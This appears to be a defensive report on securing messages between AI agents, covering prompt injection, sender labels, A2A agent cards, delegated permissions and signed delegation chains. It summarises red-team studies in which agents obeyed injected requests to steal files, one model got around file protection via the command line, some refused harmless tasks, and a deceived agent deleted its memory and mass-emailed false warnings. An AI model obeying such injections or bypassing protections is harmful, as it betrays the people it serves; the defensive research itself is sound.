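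An email has an obvious place in this scheme because a mail tool fetched it, but a direct message from another agent often doesn't. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *The Collaboration Gap*, when they had pairs of language models solve mazes with about half the squares hidden on each partner's map. Some popular model interfaces accept only one system message, at or before the start, so the system role can't be used for an ongoing conversation. Many also reject two assistant messages in a row, or a conversation that begins with an assistant message. The simplest solution is to put the other agent's messages in the user role, as if a person had typed them.

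Davidson and colleagues were concerned that models trained to help users would become too agreeable with each other. In a shared channel, the user role can also give a message unintended authority, because that role normally belongs to someone entitled to direct the agent. If the software has no other role for messages from Maria's agent, her agent could gain the supplier's authority over his own agent. If her agent asked what other customers pay, the question would arrive in the same form as one from the supplier.

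Davidson and colleagues used a system message to explain that the user was relaying another agent's words, and put a prefix before each message to show whether it came from the agent or the user. This suited an experiment in which neither agent was trying to deceive the other. But in an open channel, an outsider could type the user's prefix in the middle of a message, so the supplier's software would have to find and neutralise such imitations before the model read them.

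### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text in material an AI reads that makes the AI follow instructions from someone with no right to give them. The person who wrote the text may never have contacted the AI. *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a customer's note that turned up in the failure message of an automated software test, which doesn't look like a channel that outsiders can write to. An AI agent was sorting these failures, and one of the three open models Mikhalev tried acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs.

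Authenticating the sender doesn't prevent this. Maria's agent might copy a paragraph from a web page into a message that Brightmill then signs, and the signature would be valid even if the paragraph contained an attack.

People can write injections too, as the customer's note shows. What matters to an AI reader is therefore whether the sender is entitled to direct it. The supplier's agent should be no more willing to obey an email from Maria than one from her agent.

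### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Each instruction has an authority level that helps the model decide which one to follow in a conflict, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The *Model Spec* (2025) put OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users', and gave tool results, attachments and quoted text no authority by default. Under those rules, the supplier's agent should treat an instruction in a fetched email as information about what the sender wants.

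OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new version tells models not to get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action, and lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk. It also tells models to treat side effects as real, even in an apparent simulation, unless they have explicit instructions otherwise. An outsider should therefore be unable to get a model to carry out a harmful request by describing it as only a test.

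Under *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's rules for Claude (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Claude takes instructions from its "principals", which are Anthropic, the operator who builds a product on the model, and the users of that product. An AI agent can be an operator or user, because those terms describe roles in the conversation. Instructions from any other agent are information for Claude to consider. If an agent passes on an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved.

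Both companies thus let the supplier's software decide how to present the message from Maria's agent. If the software puts the message in a tool result, the model has clear grounds to treat it as information, but if the software uses the user role without saying who wrote the message, the model may reasonably take it as an order.

Models also don't always follow the rules. OpenAI's own tests put overall compliance with the Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover many kinds of behavior, from safety to tone, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often a model would obey a stranger's agent. OpenAI has since released newer models.

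### Weak and strong labels

Agents from different companies can send each other tasks through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). The protocol carries the sender's identity in the web request that delivers a message rather than in its text, so the model learns who sent the message only if the receiving software adds it. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested whether adding a label makes a model more likely to refuse a harmful request.

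Han ran three agent programs (hermes-agent, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each with five models from Chinese companies. The Claude Code results therefore concern Anthropic's program but not its Claude models. The attacker was another agent with valid access to the target. It asked the target to install a tool and, in a second message, to use it. The tool would have let the attacker steal a decoy file of made-up secrets.

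The weak label was one line saying that the message came through A2A. The strong label described the sender as a remote agent, called the message untrusted, and told the model not to follow instructions in it or disclose secrets. A system message repeated the strong label's warning.

The main experiment had 1,200 runs, half with each label. Han tested OpenClaw and Claude Code without a label in 200 separate runs. The table gives the results for runs in which the attacker made no false claim about who was writing. Each percentage is based on 100 runs. A request counts as accepted unless the model refused it.

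| Program | Outcome | No label | Weak label | Strong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Model accepted the request | 84% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenClaw | Attacker got the file | 73% | 49% | 18% |
| Claude Code | Model accepted the request | 74% | 42% | 13% |
| Claude Code | Attacker got the file | 68% | 32% | 2% |

On hermes-agent, which has the strong label built in, the model accepted 72% of requests with the weak label and 34% with the strong one. Naming the channel helped much less than also telling the model how to treat the message. But the strong label added a description of the sender, explicit prohibitions and the system message together, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered the acceptance rate.

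The comparison with no label is less reliable than it appears in the table, because Han ran those tests on different days and the results drift. In an earlier batch of unlabelled runs on OpenClaw, the same attack obtained the file 35% of the time, compared with 73% in this one. To check, Han compared no label with the weak label in 120 runs on a single day. The weak label again lowered acceptance, from 87% to 77% on OpenClaw and from 73% to 57% on Claude Code, but neither difference was statistically significant. This check didn't include the strong label. Its advantage over the weak label, 29 to 41 percentage points depending on the program, is harder to attribute to drift, although Han ran those conditions one after another too.

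The model mattered as much as the label. With the strong label and no false claim, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each accepted none of its 60 requests, while Kimi K2.7 Code accepted 62%. Someone who designs a label for a public channel usually can't choose which model will read it, so results are likely to vary widely between recipients.

### When the attacker claims to be the user

In half of the main runs, the attacker added a line claiming that the message came directly from the user. These are the shares of requests that the models accepted:

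| Program | Label | No false claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Weak | 42% | 49% |
| Claude Code | Strong | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | Weak | 69% | 86% |
| OpenClaw | Strong | 28% | 23% |
| hermes-agent | Weak | 72% | 71% |
| hermes-agent | Strong | 34% | 52% |

Averaged over the three programs, the strong label reduced acceptance by 36 percentage points without a false claim and by 26 with one. The false claim eliminated the label's advantage on Claude Code. On OpenClaw the label still worked very well, and the small drop from 28% to 23% could easily be chance. Han's statistical analysis confirms that the false claim weakened the strong label overall, but the plausible size of the effect ranges from barely noticeable to nearly fourfold.

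The programs differ in their prompts, memory and file protection, and any of these could explain why Claude Code did so much worse than OpenClaw. The labels also differed. Neither gateway passed on the sender's identity, so Han had to fill in a fixed name, "remote-agent" on Claude Code and, confusingly, "user" on OpenClaw.

In these runs, the model had to choose between two contradictory pieces of text and could not verify either. The receiving software, by contrast, can check a signature or login before the model reads anything. The software should then write the label based on the result, and prevent the sender from imitating that label in the message. Han tested no messages with cryptographic proof of origin, so the experiment can't show how well a label works when the software has verified the sender.

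The 13% and 28% acceptance rates come from one family of attacks, and the attacker never adapted to the label. Han cites earlier research in which adapted attacks broke most published defences against prompt injection, so a persistent attacker might do considerably better.

### Memories of earlier requests

Many agents save notes to read in later conversations. Han tested the effect of such notes in 320 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, using four combinations of program, label and false claim. Some agents had a note that they had refused a similar request from another agent, some had a note that they had carried it out, and some had both notes.

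With no note, the model accepted 40% of requests. A note about refusing reduced this to 6%, and a note about complying raised it to 81%. With both notes, it accepted 41% or 44%, depending on their order. On Claude Code with the strong label and no false claim, a single note about complying raised acceptance from 10% to 80%.

Han concludes that memory had a larger effect than any label, though the difference is modest on these figures. The two notes produced results 75 points apart, while the weak and strong labels were 67 points apart for the same model. Han also chose combinations that left room for acceptance to rise or fall. Even if the two effects were equal, one mistake could undo much of a label's benefit the next time a similar request arrives.

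OpenAI's latest Model Spec has a new subsection on how memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A note that a supplier dislikes early calls can help a model understand what he wants, but a note that his AI agent once sent a price list to a stranger is no evidence that he wanted it sent.

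The software can reduce this risk by storing each note's source with it and showing the source whenever the model rereads the note. In Han's previous experiments, the model refused every attack once the memory was labelled untrusted. The notes in the new experiment had no such label. Han wrote these notes for the test and did not examine whether an attacker could plant a note.

### What the strong label did to harmless requests

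A label that makes a model refuse everything would also stop attacks, so Han ran 480 tests with harmless requests from another agent, using three of the models on OpenClaw and Claude Code. The requests were either to read a file and save a short summary or to register a simple calculator tool.

On OpenClaw, the models completed all 240 tasks with or without the label, though the labelled summaries took up to 19 seconds longer on average. On Claude Code, they completed 119 of 120 tasks without the label and only 78 of 120 with it. The entire drop came from DeepSeek and GLM. The table shows how many of the 20 attempts at each task succeeded on Claude Code.

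| Model | Summary, no label | Summary, strong label | Calculator, no label | Calculator, strong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

GLM refused every calculator request and four of the summaries. When DeepSeek didn't complete the calculator task, the cause was usually Claude Code's protection for sensitive files. MiniMax completed the calculator task every time, but in several runs it used the command line to get around the same protection.

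The calculator request is a hard test because it resembles the attack. In both, an outside agent asks for a new tool, and a careful supplier might want his agent to refuse all such requests. The lost summaries are more clearly a drawback.

GLM's results also depended on the surrounding program. On OpenClaw with the strong label, GLM refused all 20 ordinary attacks and completed all 20 calculator tasks. On Claude Code, with nearly the same label, it refused both the attacks and the calculator tasks. A developer who copies a label from one program to another should therefore test it again there, with harmless requests as well as attacks.

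### Enforcing permissions outside the model

A label reduces the chance that a model will obey an attacker, but the attacker can try again. If a model obeys one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts won't be independent, since an agent may become harder to fool if it remembers refusing and easier to fool if it remembers complying.

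A permission that other software enforces doesn't depend on how the model interprets a message. If the supplier's agent has no way to send attachments, no message can make it send one. In the tests that Mikhalev describes, the limits outside the model held even though one model acted on the injected note almost every time.

Such limits can fail if they are poorly designed. In Han's main experiment, the models accepted 591 harmful requests. The programs' own protections stopped 234 of those attacks, 17 failed partway, and the attacker got the file in the other 340. Han hadn't set different privilege levels for A2A messages, so a remote agent could ask for anything that the program could do. A rule about one tool also achieves little if a different tool can make the same change, as MiniMax's workaround through the command line shows.

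*Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* (alokrm, October 2026) sets out a design that assumes the model will sometimes obey an injection. It could work like this for the supplier's agent.

1. Before the model reads any mail, the application writes a task record. The record names the supplier as the person the agent is acting for and gives the purpose as answering scheduling requests. It allows the agent to read his mail and calendar and to change the times of existing meetings.
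2. The model reads the message from Maria's agent and proposes an action, such as moving Thursday's call to three o'clock. It can't carry out the action itself.
3. Ordinary program code compares the action, its target and its destination with the record. The new meeting time passes. A proposal to email a price list to another company fails, even if the message has convinced the model that the supplier asked for it.
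4. If an action needs approval, the application asks the supplier and stores the answer where the model can't write, as with Brightmill's payments.
5. The calendar tool makes the change using the supplier's own access rights. It doesn't use a shared agent account, which might have access to other people's calendars.

Only the application writes to the record, so neither the message nor the model can add permissions to it. But a false message can still cause any action the record allows, such as moving the call to the wrong hour. The record also has to be specific. If the supplier's only instruction is "manage my mail", the code in step 3 has little to check a proposal against.

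### Tracking where each detail came from

The same action can be safe or dangerous depending on the source of its details. A supplier may want his agent to send contracts to addresses in his address book, but not to an address the agent has just read in a message from outside. A list of permitted actions can't distinguish these cases unless the software also tracks where the address came from.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that does this. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the outside message and extracts details such as the proposed time. As the program runs, the system records the source of every detail and checks it before each action, so it can refuse to send a contract to an address that came from an outside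 message. The attacker can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it never received the message.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs involving email, banking and similar services. An undefended agent completed 84%, so the protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth. Those figures are for models from 2025, and the reduction may be smaller with newer ones. But some of it comes from the design. If the supplier tells his agent to do whatever Maria's email asks, nobody can plan the steps without first reading the email.

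CaMeL also can't ensure that an outside message is true. If Maria's agent sends the wrong time, the system will record that the time came from Maria's agent and put it in the calendar. A list of permitted actions can't determine everything the model writes, either. The supplier's agent may be allowed to answer Maria's agent but still have to decide whether to mention that the supplier is unavailable on Thursday because of a hospital appointment. A label that identifies the reader as another company's agent can help the model leave that out, while the application controls where the reply goes.

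## Keeping identity and permission through chains of agents

So far, the supplier's agent and Maria's agent have dealt with each other directly. An agent can also hand part of a job to another agent, which may hand it on again. A *delegation chain* is the sequence of people and agents through which a task or permission has passed. The recipient at the end of a long chain may know very little about who asked for what.

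### One hotel booking and four transfers

Suppose Maria is going to visit the supplier with Priya, a colleague in accounts.

1. Maria tells her agent to book two hotel rooms for Tuesday at no more than €150 each.
2. Her agent sends the request to an agent run by Wayfarer, a travel company.
3. Wayfarer's agent passes the job to an agent run by Roomdesk, a subcontractor that books hotels.
4. Roomdesk's agent emails Priya: "Your room for Tuesday is ready. Please send a card number to guarantee it."

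Assume that every company checks logins and that nobody uses the delegation methods described below.

| Receiver | Verifiable sender | Verifiable responsible person | Verifiable permission | What an "AI" label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's agent | Maria's company account | Maria | Her instruction, within Brightmill's rules | Nothing, since Maria wrote the request |
| Wayfarer's agent | Brightmill's agent | Brightmill, but Maria's name is only text | Brightmill may book rooms, but the €150 limit is only text | Whose trip it is and how much the agent may spend |
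| Roomdesk's agent | Wayfarer's agent | Wayfarer | Wayfarer may book rooms | That the job began at Brightmill |
| Priya | The domain roomdesk.example | At most, someone at Roomdesk | None | That Maria wanted the room, and whether anyone agreed to the card request |

Priya's mail client could accurately label the last message "AI", but an outsider who had heard about the trip could get the same label by sending the same request from a newly registered domain that passes DMARC. The proposed Agent-of header wouldn't help Priya tell the two messages apart either, because Maria's address doesn't align with Roomdesk's signature.

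### Agent cards

Maria's agent has to find Wayfarer's agent before it can ask for anything. Under A2A, the protocol for sending tasks between companies' agents, each agent has an *agent card*, a file that lists the agent's skills, its web addresses and the ways a client can log in. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it.

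Wayfarer can sign its card with a private key, much as Brightmill signs its email. Wayfarer's software first puts the card's fields in a standard order and format, so the same card always produces the same bytes. According to AG2's developer guide *Card Signing*, signing and checking are optional and independent of each other, so a signature doesn't help a client that doesn't check it.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that use agent cards. An attacker can copy a trusted company's card and change only the address where clients send their work. An attacker can also hide instructions in a card's description, which the client's model may read and follow. Checking the card's signature stops the first attack if the client already knows which key belongs to the trusted company. But a hostile company can still hide instructions in its own card and sign it.

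As Ghumare points out, a valid signature protects the card's contents, but the client must still decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. A2A has no standard registry, so Brightmill could keep its own list of approved travel companies and their keys, as the supplier does with email domains.

### Workload identities and signed requests

A card describes an agent in general. To find out who is making a particular request, Wayfarer needs to authenticate the connection or the request itself.

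The question "Which agent is this?" can have several answers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model, the agent's configuration, the running copy of the program, and the permission someone else has given it. Maria's agent and Wayfarer's agent might use the same model, and Brightmill might run fifty copies of one agent at once.

A *workload identity* belongs to one running copy of a program. A system such as SPIFFE checks the program's properties and gives it a short-lived certificate to show other servers. Otsuka and colleagues note that this authenticates the container but not the content. If a hidden instruction has taken over Maria's agent, the agent's certificate remains valid.

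Workloads can also sign their requests using the method in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026). The revision that Sheffer (2026) announced in April protects a request even when proxies decrypt the traffic on the way.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a similar check for agents that visit public websites. The check needs no earlier relationship between the agent and the site.

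1. The agent's operator publishes a set of public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request and includes that address.
3. The site fetches the keys and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that someone with one of the published keys signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator whose address has a bad reputation can also switch to a new one. The method is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

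The signature must cover the site or page that the agent is contacting, so Wayfarer can't reuse Brightmill's signature on a new request to Roomdesk. This stops Wayfarer from posing as Brightmill, but Roomdesk doesn't receive Brightmill's identity unless something else carries it. The draft leaves delegation out of scope. A related draft, *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026), includes a delegation option among its ways of distributing keys.

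### Delegated permission

OAuth is the standard behind the screens where you choose whether to let an app read your calendar. If you agree, an authorisation server gives the app a *token* that specifies what it may do, so the app never needs your password.

An agent that simply uses Maria's own access looks exactly like Maria to the service. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead, where the agent proves that it acts for Maria but remains identifiable as an agent. A token can do this by naming both of them. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) has an example that extends the idea to a chain. Adapted to the hotel booking, the main part would look like this:

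```
"sub": "maria@brightmill.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "agent@wayfarer.example",
  "act": { "sub": "agent@brightmill.example" }
}
```

The permission comes from Maria. Brightmill's agent had it before, and Wayfarer's agent is using it now. The example token also expires and applies to one task and one kind of action. AGNTCY, which develops open identity tools for agents, doesn't issue tokens like this yet.

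Roomdesk can rely on such a token only if it trusts the server that issued it. That trust is easy to establish inside one company, where South finds that OAuth works well, but harder between companies. AGNTCY explains that before a caller can use a partner's agent, someone usually has to register the caller with the partner's authorisation server, once per partner and per agent. A draft published through the IETF would use OAuth "transaction tokens" to carry a user's identity through A2A chains, but AGNTCY describes them as a solution within a single trust domain. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying permission over several transfers.

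A2A does let an agent ask for more permission. If the only available hotel costs €180, Roomdesk's agent can pause its task and ask for authorisation. Wayfarer's agent and then Maria's agent also pause and pass the request up until it reaches Maria. The protocol doesn't specify what her approval covers, how long it lasts or how she can withdraw it. It does forbid agents to treat the pause itself as permission, or to assume that one approval also covers later messages.

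AGNTCY also points out that an A2A request has no field naming the operation the sender wants, so the receiver has to infer it from the text. Wayfarer's software can't easily compare "sort out Tuesday for Maria" with a list of permitted actions. AGNTCY proposes adding a field where the sender declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow the sender's existing permissions, since otherwise anyone could gain a permission by declaring it.

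| Mechanism | What a successful check establishes | How far it carries identity |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | The holder of a particular key published this description | To anyone who fetches the card, but it isn't tied to a request |
| Workload identity | A particular running program is making the request | To the next service |
| Signed web request | The holder of a key at a named address signed this request | Through proxies to the named site, but not into the next agent's request |
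| OAuth token | An authorisation server granted this permission | To services that trust that server; further only if new tokens name the earlier parties |

None of these reaches Priya's inbox, where her mail client can check only the domain that sent the last email.

### Gaps in the A2A specification

A company that follows the A2A specification carefully and turns on every optional safeguard may still have these problems. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using language models to break the specification into 929 statements and build a map of everything an A2A exchange can do. The researchers then searched the map for attacks in which every participant, including the attacker, obeys the rules. An automated check accepted 16 candidates. Three of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 11, rejected 4 and found 1 duplicate.

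They consider the loss of identity over several transfers one of the two most severe findings. Each agent can identify only its immediate caller. If Roomdesk's agent asks for a login to a hotel site, Maria receives a request that seems to come from her own agent and has no reliable way to find out who wants the login or why. If she supplies it, a dishonest company in the middle of the chain could keep it and reuse it.

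A2A also doesn't give conversations an owner. Agents group related tasks under a shared identifier, and any authenticated client that knows the identifier can add a task. Another Wayfarer customer who learned the identifier of Maria's conversation could get answers that draw on her earlier messages.

Lotfi and colleagues also found that nothing in the protocol verifies an agent's claimed skills. An agent can sign a card that says it specialises in medical travel, receive a passenger's health details, keep them and send back a fake booking. The signature shows who made the claim but not whether it is true. Lotfi and colleagues suggest letting a third party vouch for particular skills, though even an accurate certificate couldn't guarantee how an agent will behave each time it is used.

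These are gaps in a specification, and the researchers did not attack any company's live system. A company might add its own checks, but it can't assume its partners have done the same. Lotfi and colleagues reported the two most severe gaps to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in A2A and two other protocols that let a valid message change an identity, a route or stored information beyond what the task allows.

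### An agent that trusted a display name

Software can also lose track of identity even when the platform has supplied it correctly. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, files and access to Discord, a chat service. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers both used the agents normally and tried to break them.

One researcher tried to impersonate the owner of an agent called Ash by changing their Discord display name to the owner's name, "Chris". In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner. At the researcher's request, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings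 and gave the researcher administrative access.

After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to tell Ash that a named person was planning violence, and asked it to spread the warning. Ash emailed its full contact list. The emails came from Ash's real account, so authenticating the sender would not have helped the recipients. They needed to know who had told Ash to send the message.

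This result comes from one agent with one underlying model, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work, only that remembering suspicious behaviour in one channel doesn't protect the agent in the next. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions. Having the software compare the IDs before the model reads the message would be safer still, because the model's judgement varied with the context. Neither fix works automatically outside Discord. An agent that also uses email and A2A needs a record linking the owner's Discord ID to their email address and A2A credentials.

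### How quickly labels disappear

Labels can also vanish by accident when software copies, converts or summarises a message. If each transfer keeps a label with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that it survives $n$ transfers is

$$S = q^n.$$

| Chance of surviving each transfer | After 4 transfers | After 10 transfers | Transfers until half are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 92% | 82% | About 34 |
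| 0.95 | 81% | 60% | About 14 |

A system that loses one label in fifty at each transfer loses almost one in five over ten transfers. To keep 99% of labels over ten transfers, it would have to preserve about 99.9% of them at each one.

Lost labels also make unlabelled messages harder to interpret. Suppose half of all messages come from agents and start with a label, and the other half come from people and never have one. If a label has a 0.95 chance of surviving each transfer, 29% of the unlabelled messages after ten transfers are from agents. If the chance is 0.98, the figure is 15%.

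In practice, label losses are rarely independent. If one program strips every label, no label survives any chain that includes it. This fault is easier to find than random loss, because a test message sent through each route would reveal the program, whereas a random 2% loss could go unnoticed for months.

### Adding a signed record at each step

Instead of passing along one label, each company can add a signed record of what it received and what it allowed next. For step $i$, the record could be

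$$r_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{k_i}\big(H(r_{i-1}),\; m_i,\; P_i,\; b_i,\; t_i\big),$$

where $k_i$ is the company's private key, $H(r_{i-1})$ is a hash of the previous record, $m_i$ is a hash of the message, $P_i$ is the set of permitted actions, $b_i$ is the next recipient and $t_i$ is the expiry time. The first record has no predecessor. The receiver also checks that

$$P_i \subseteq P_{i-1},$$

so no company can grant more than it was given.

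Brightmill's record allows Wayfarer to book two hotel rooms at up to €150 each, and Wayfarer's record passes that permission to Roomdesk. If Priya's mail client could read these records, it would find that Maria asked for the rooms but nobody gave Roomdesk permission to collect card numbers. The client could then hold the request and show Priya the number of Brightmill's travel desk.

Even with these records, a 2% chance of failure at each transfer would leave 18% of requests with a broken chain after ten transfers. But the receiver would know which ones, because a hash wouldn't match or Brightmill's first record would be missing. Naming the next recipient also stops an outsider from taking Brightmill's record and attaching their own request to it.

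All this depends on the receiver insisting on a complete chain. If Roomdesk also accepts bookings without one, an attacker will leave it out. But refusing every incomplete chain turns away some honest customers, so Roomdesk could require the full chain only for expensive bookings and accept Wayfarer's word for the rest.

If each record takes 1,000 bytes, ten records add 10,000 bytes to a message. That hardly matters for a contract, but it is over 200 times the length of the message about moving Thursday's call. A chat service could store the records separately and send a link, but the receiver could then read them only while the link works.

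A complete chain reveals private information. It shows Roomdesk who is travelling, who employs her and that she will pay up to €150, which Roomdesk's agent could use to quote a higher price. It also shows Brightmill which subcontractors Wayfarer uses. Brightmill could replace Maria's name with a reference number that only Brightmill can look up. Hiding the price limit is harder, because Roomdesk has to know it to obey it. Wayfarer could instead keep the limit to itself and check each quote before accepting it.

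Every company in the chain has to protect its private key, publish the public one, replace both from time to time and withdraw them after a theft. Under the method that Meunier and Major propose, an operator publishes a new key beside the old one before removing the old one, and sites continue to recognise the operator by its web address. A dispute about the booking may arise a year later, so somebody also has to keep the old public keys. Checking ten records may require keys from ten companies. If each company's keys are independently available 99.9% of the time, about one such check in a hundred will fail because a key is unavailable.

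Roomdesk could also sign a false statement that the hotel had confirmed the room. The signature would make it harder for Roomdesk to deny later that it made the statement, which would help in a dispute, but Priya still wouldn't have a room.

### Services that want an AI

Most checks in this field are meant to keep automated senders out or mark them. But some services are now built for agents and need to keep out simple scripts, which can submit thousands of junk requests without the expense of running a model. Authenticating the sender's identity doesn't help, because a script can use an agent's key.

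*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes a test that gives evidence that a language model is taking part. A service fills a passage with randomly chosen facts, calculates the answer to a question about them, and then asks the question. For example, a passage might describe deliveries to three warehouses and ask which one has the most crates left. This should be easy for a language model but hard for a program that follows simple rules.

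Eight language models answered 96.5% of the challenges correctly, using 1,647 tokens (short pieces of text) on average. Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from the way they used a website. They collected 720 visits from twelve people, six configurations of ordinary bots and three of agents, all doing shopping tasks. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks left out of their training. Three agent configurations are too few to show much about how well the classifiers would recognise an unfamiliar agent.

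Passing the challenge is weaker evidence than the name suggests, because a person can read the passage and answer, and a script can send the question to a model and then submit junk it had prepared in advance. If tokens cost, for example, €2 per million, 10,000 correct answers would cost the script's owner about €33. That might discourage someone who posts worthless submissions in bulk, but not someone who expects to earn a euro from each.

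The check also doesn't show a service who is responsible or what the agent may do. Wayfarer might use it on a free enquiry form that scripts keep flooding, but for a booking, Wayfarer needs to know that Brightmill will pay.

### Whether channel controls scale

Supporters of authentication and permission checks can argue that they scale well to large numbers of agents. With public keys, 1,000 agents need only 1,000 key pairs, whereas giving every pair of agents a shared secret would require 499,500 secrets. Software can check the signature on every message without getting tired, unlike people reading badges, and can apply the same spending limit to every agent.

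Many companies haven't taken even the first step of giving agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations did so, while 45.6% ran agents on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, nobody can tell from the log which of them booked a hotel room, and withdrawing the key stops all ten. Better administration could fix this, because the controls exist but companies aren't using them.

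Mixed authorship is one difficulty that remains even when every agent has its own key. Maria might write half of a message, her agent add the hotel details, and Wayfarer's agent add the cancellation terms. A signature can show who sent the finished message, but not who wrote each sentence unless every program records its changes.

Summaries are worse, because one sentence can depend on many sources. Suppose Maria's agent summarises 20 messages, and each independently has a 5% chance of coming from an unverified sender. The chance that at least one does is

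$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The agent can link each important detail in the summary to its source, so that Maria can check the address without rereading all 20 messages. This works better than giving the whole summary one label. If a single unverified source made the whole summary unverified, most summaries would have the warning, and Maria would soon ignore it. A label based on the majority of sources would hide the one false message that changed the meeting place.

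Authentication also can't reveal that an authenticated agent has come under someone else's control. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to keep a link to a shared "constitution" that the researcher could edit. New rules there later led Ash to remove people from the Discord server and try to shut down other agents. Ash also passed the link to another agent without being asked. Ash's account was genuine throughout, but narrow permissions would have limited the damage.

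South notes that an agent in a group chat may serve people with different levels of access, and that no popular protocol supports this. If Priya can see salaries and Maria can't, an agent that answers them both in one room needs a rule for what it may say. The simplest rule is to use only information that everyone in the room may see, but adding one outside guest could then leave the agent with very little information it could use.

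Human attention is the hardest limit to get around. Suppose Maria has five agents, each of which hands work to four others, and each of those hands work to four more. Issuing credentials to all 105 agents is comparatively easy. But if each agent asks her for one approval a day, and each request takes her half a minute, she will spend about 52 minutes a day on approvals. South expects people to face thousands of such requests and to approve them by reflex.

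Channel controls therefore scale well when software can enforce the decision, but not when a person has to interpret the whole chain. Brightmill can reduce the need for that interpretation by making each company responsible for the next one in the chain. Wayfarer chose Roomdesk, so Wayfarer should deal with Roomdesk's mistakes, as a travel company would if a human subcontractor had lost the booking. Maria's agent can refuse anything over €150 without asking her, and needs to tell her only if there is no cheaper room.

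The confirmation can also return through the same chain as the request. Roomdesk reports to Wayfarer, Wayfarer reports to Maria's agent, and Maria's agent writes to Priya from Brightmill's domain. Priya's client can then verify the sender and show Maria as the responsible person. This takes a little longer, and Brightmill signs information it hasn't checked, so the message should say "Wayfarer reports that your room is booked." Maria's agent has no reason to ask for a card number, because Brightmill pays Wayfarer by invoice. If Priya receives such a request from an unfamiliar domain, she can ignore it without working out which of three agents sent it.

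## Measuring whether the design works

Suppose Brightmill, a company with 800 employees, adds AI labels, warnings and posting limits to its chat. It needs more than one measure to find out whether they help. The chat might label nearly every agent correctly while readers ignore the labels, or readers might use the labels well but not see them on forwarded messages.

### Six measures and their ground truth

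*Ground truth* is the correct answer that a tester scores a result against. The most reliable way to get it is to send *seeded messages*, which the testers made themselves, so they know where each one came from.

| Measure | What to count | Where the ground truth comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI messages that carry an AI label | Seeded messages from agents, plus confidential questions to a sample of senders |
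| False labels | Human messages that carry an AI label | Messages that volunteers type while a tester watches |
| Spoofing success | Attempts that put a false label on screen, and readers who believe it | The testers' list of what they forged |
| Label survival | Labels still attached after a forward, quotation or export | A serial number in each seeded message |
| Comprehension | Readers who can say who sent a message and whether anyone reviewed it | The server's log |
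| Decisions | Good and bad requests that readers act on | Seeded requests with a known right response |

Indicator used seeded posts in its audits of social networks, so every missing label was a known error. IPTC points out that in the March 2026 audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, so their failures all involved other companies' generators. That pattern would help an engineer, but Indicator's averages hid it. Brightmill should therefore report coverage separately for each agent, device and route. If it seeds 200 messages and finds labels on 95% of them, the margin of error is about three percentage points.

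Seeded messages test only the routes that the testers think of, so they won't reveal that Maria's colleague in sales pastes AI-written notes into his own account. To estimate how common this is, Brightmill could pick 300 unlabelled messages at random and ask their senders how they wrote them, promising that nobody will get into trouble. Some senders will still lie, so the true figure is probably higher than the answers suggest.

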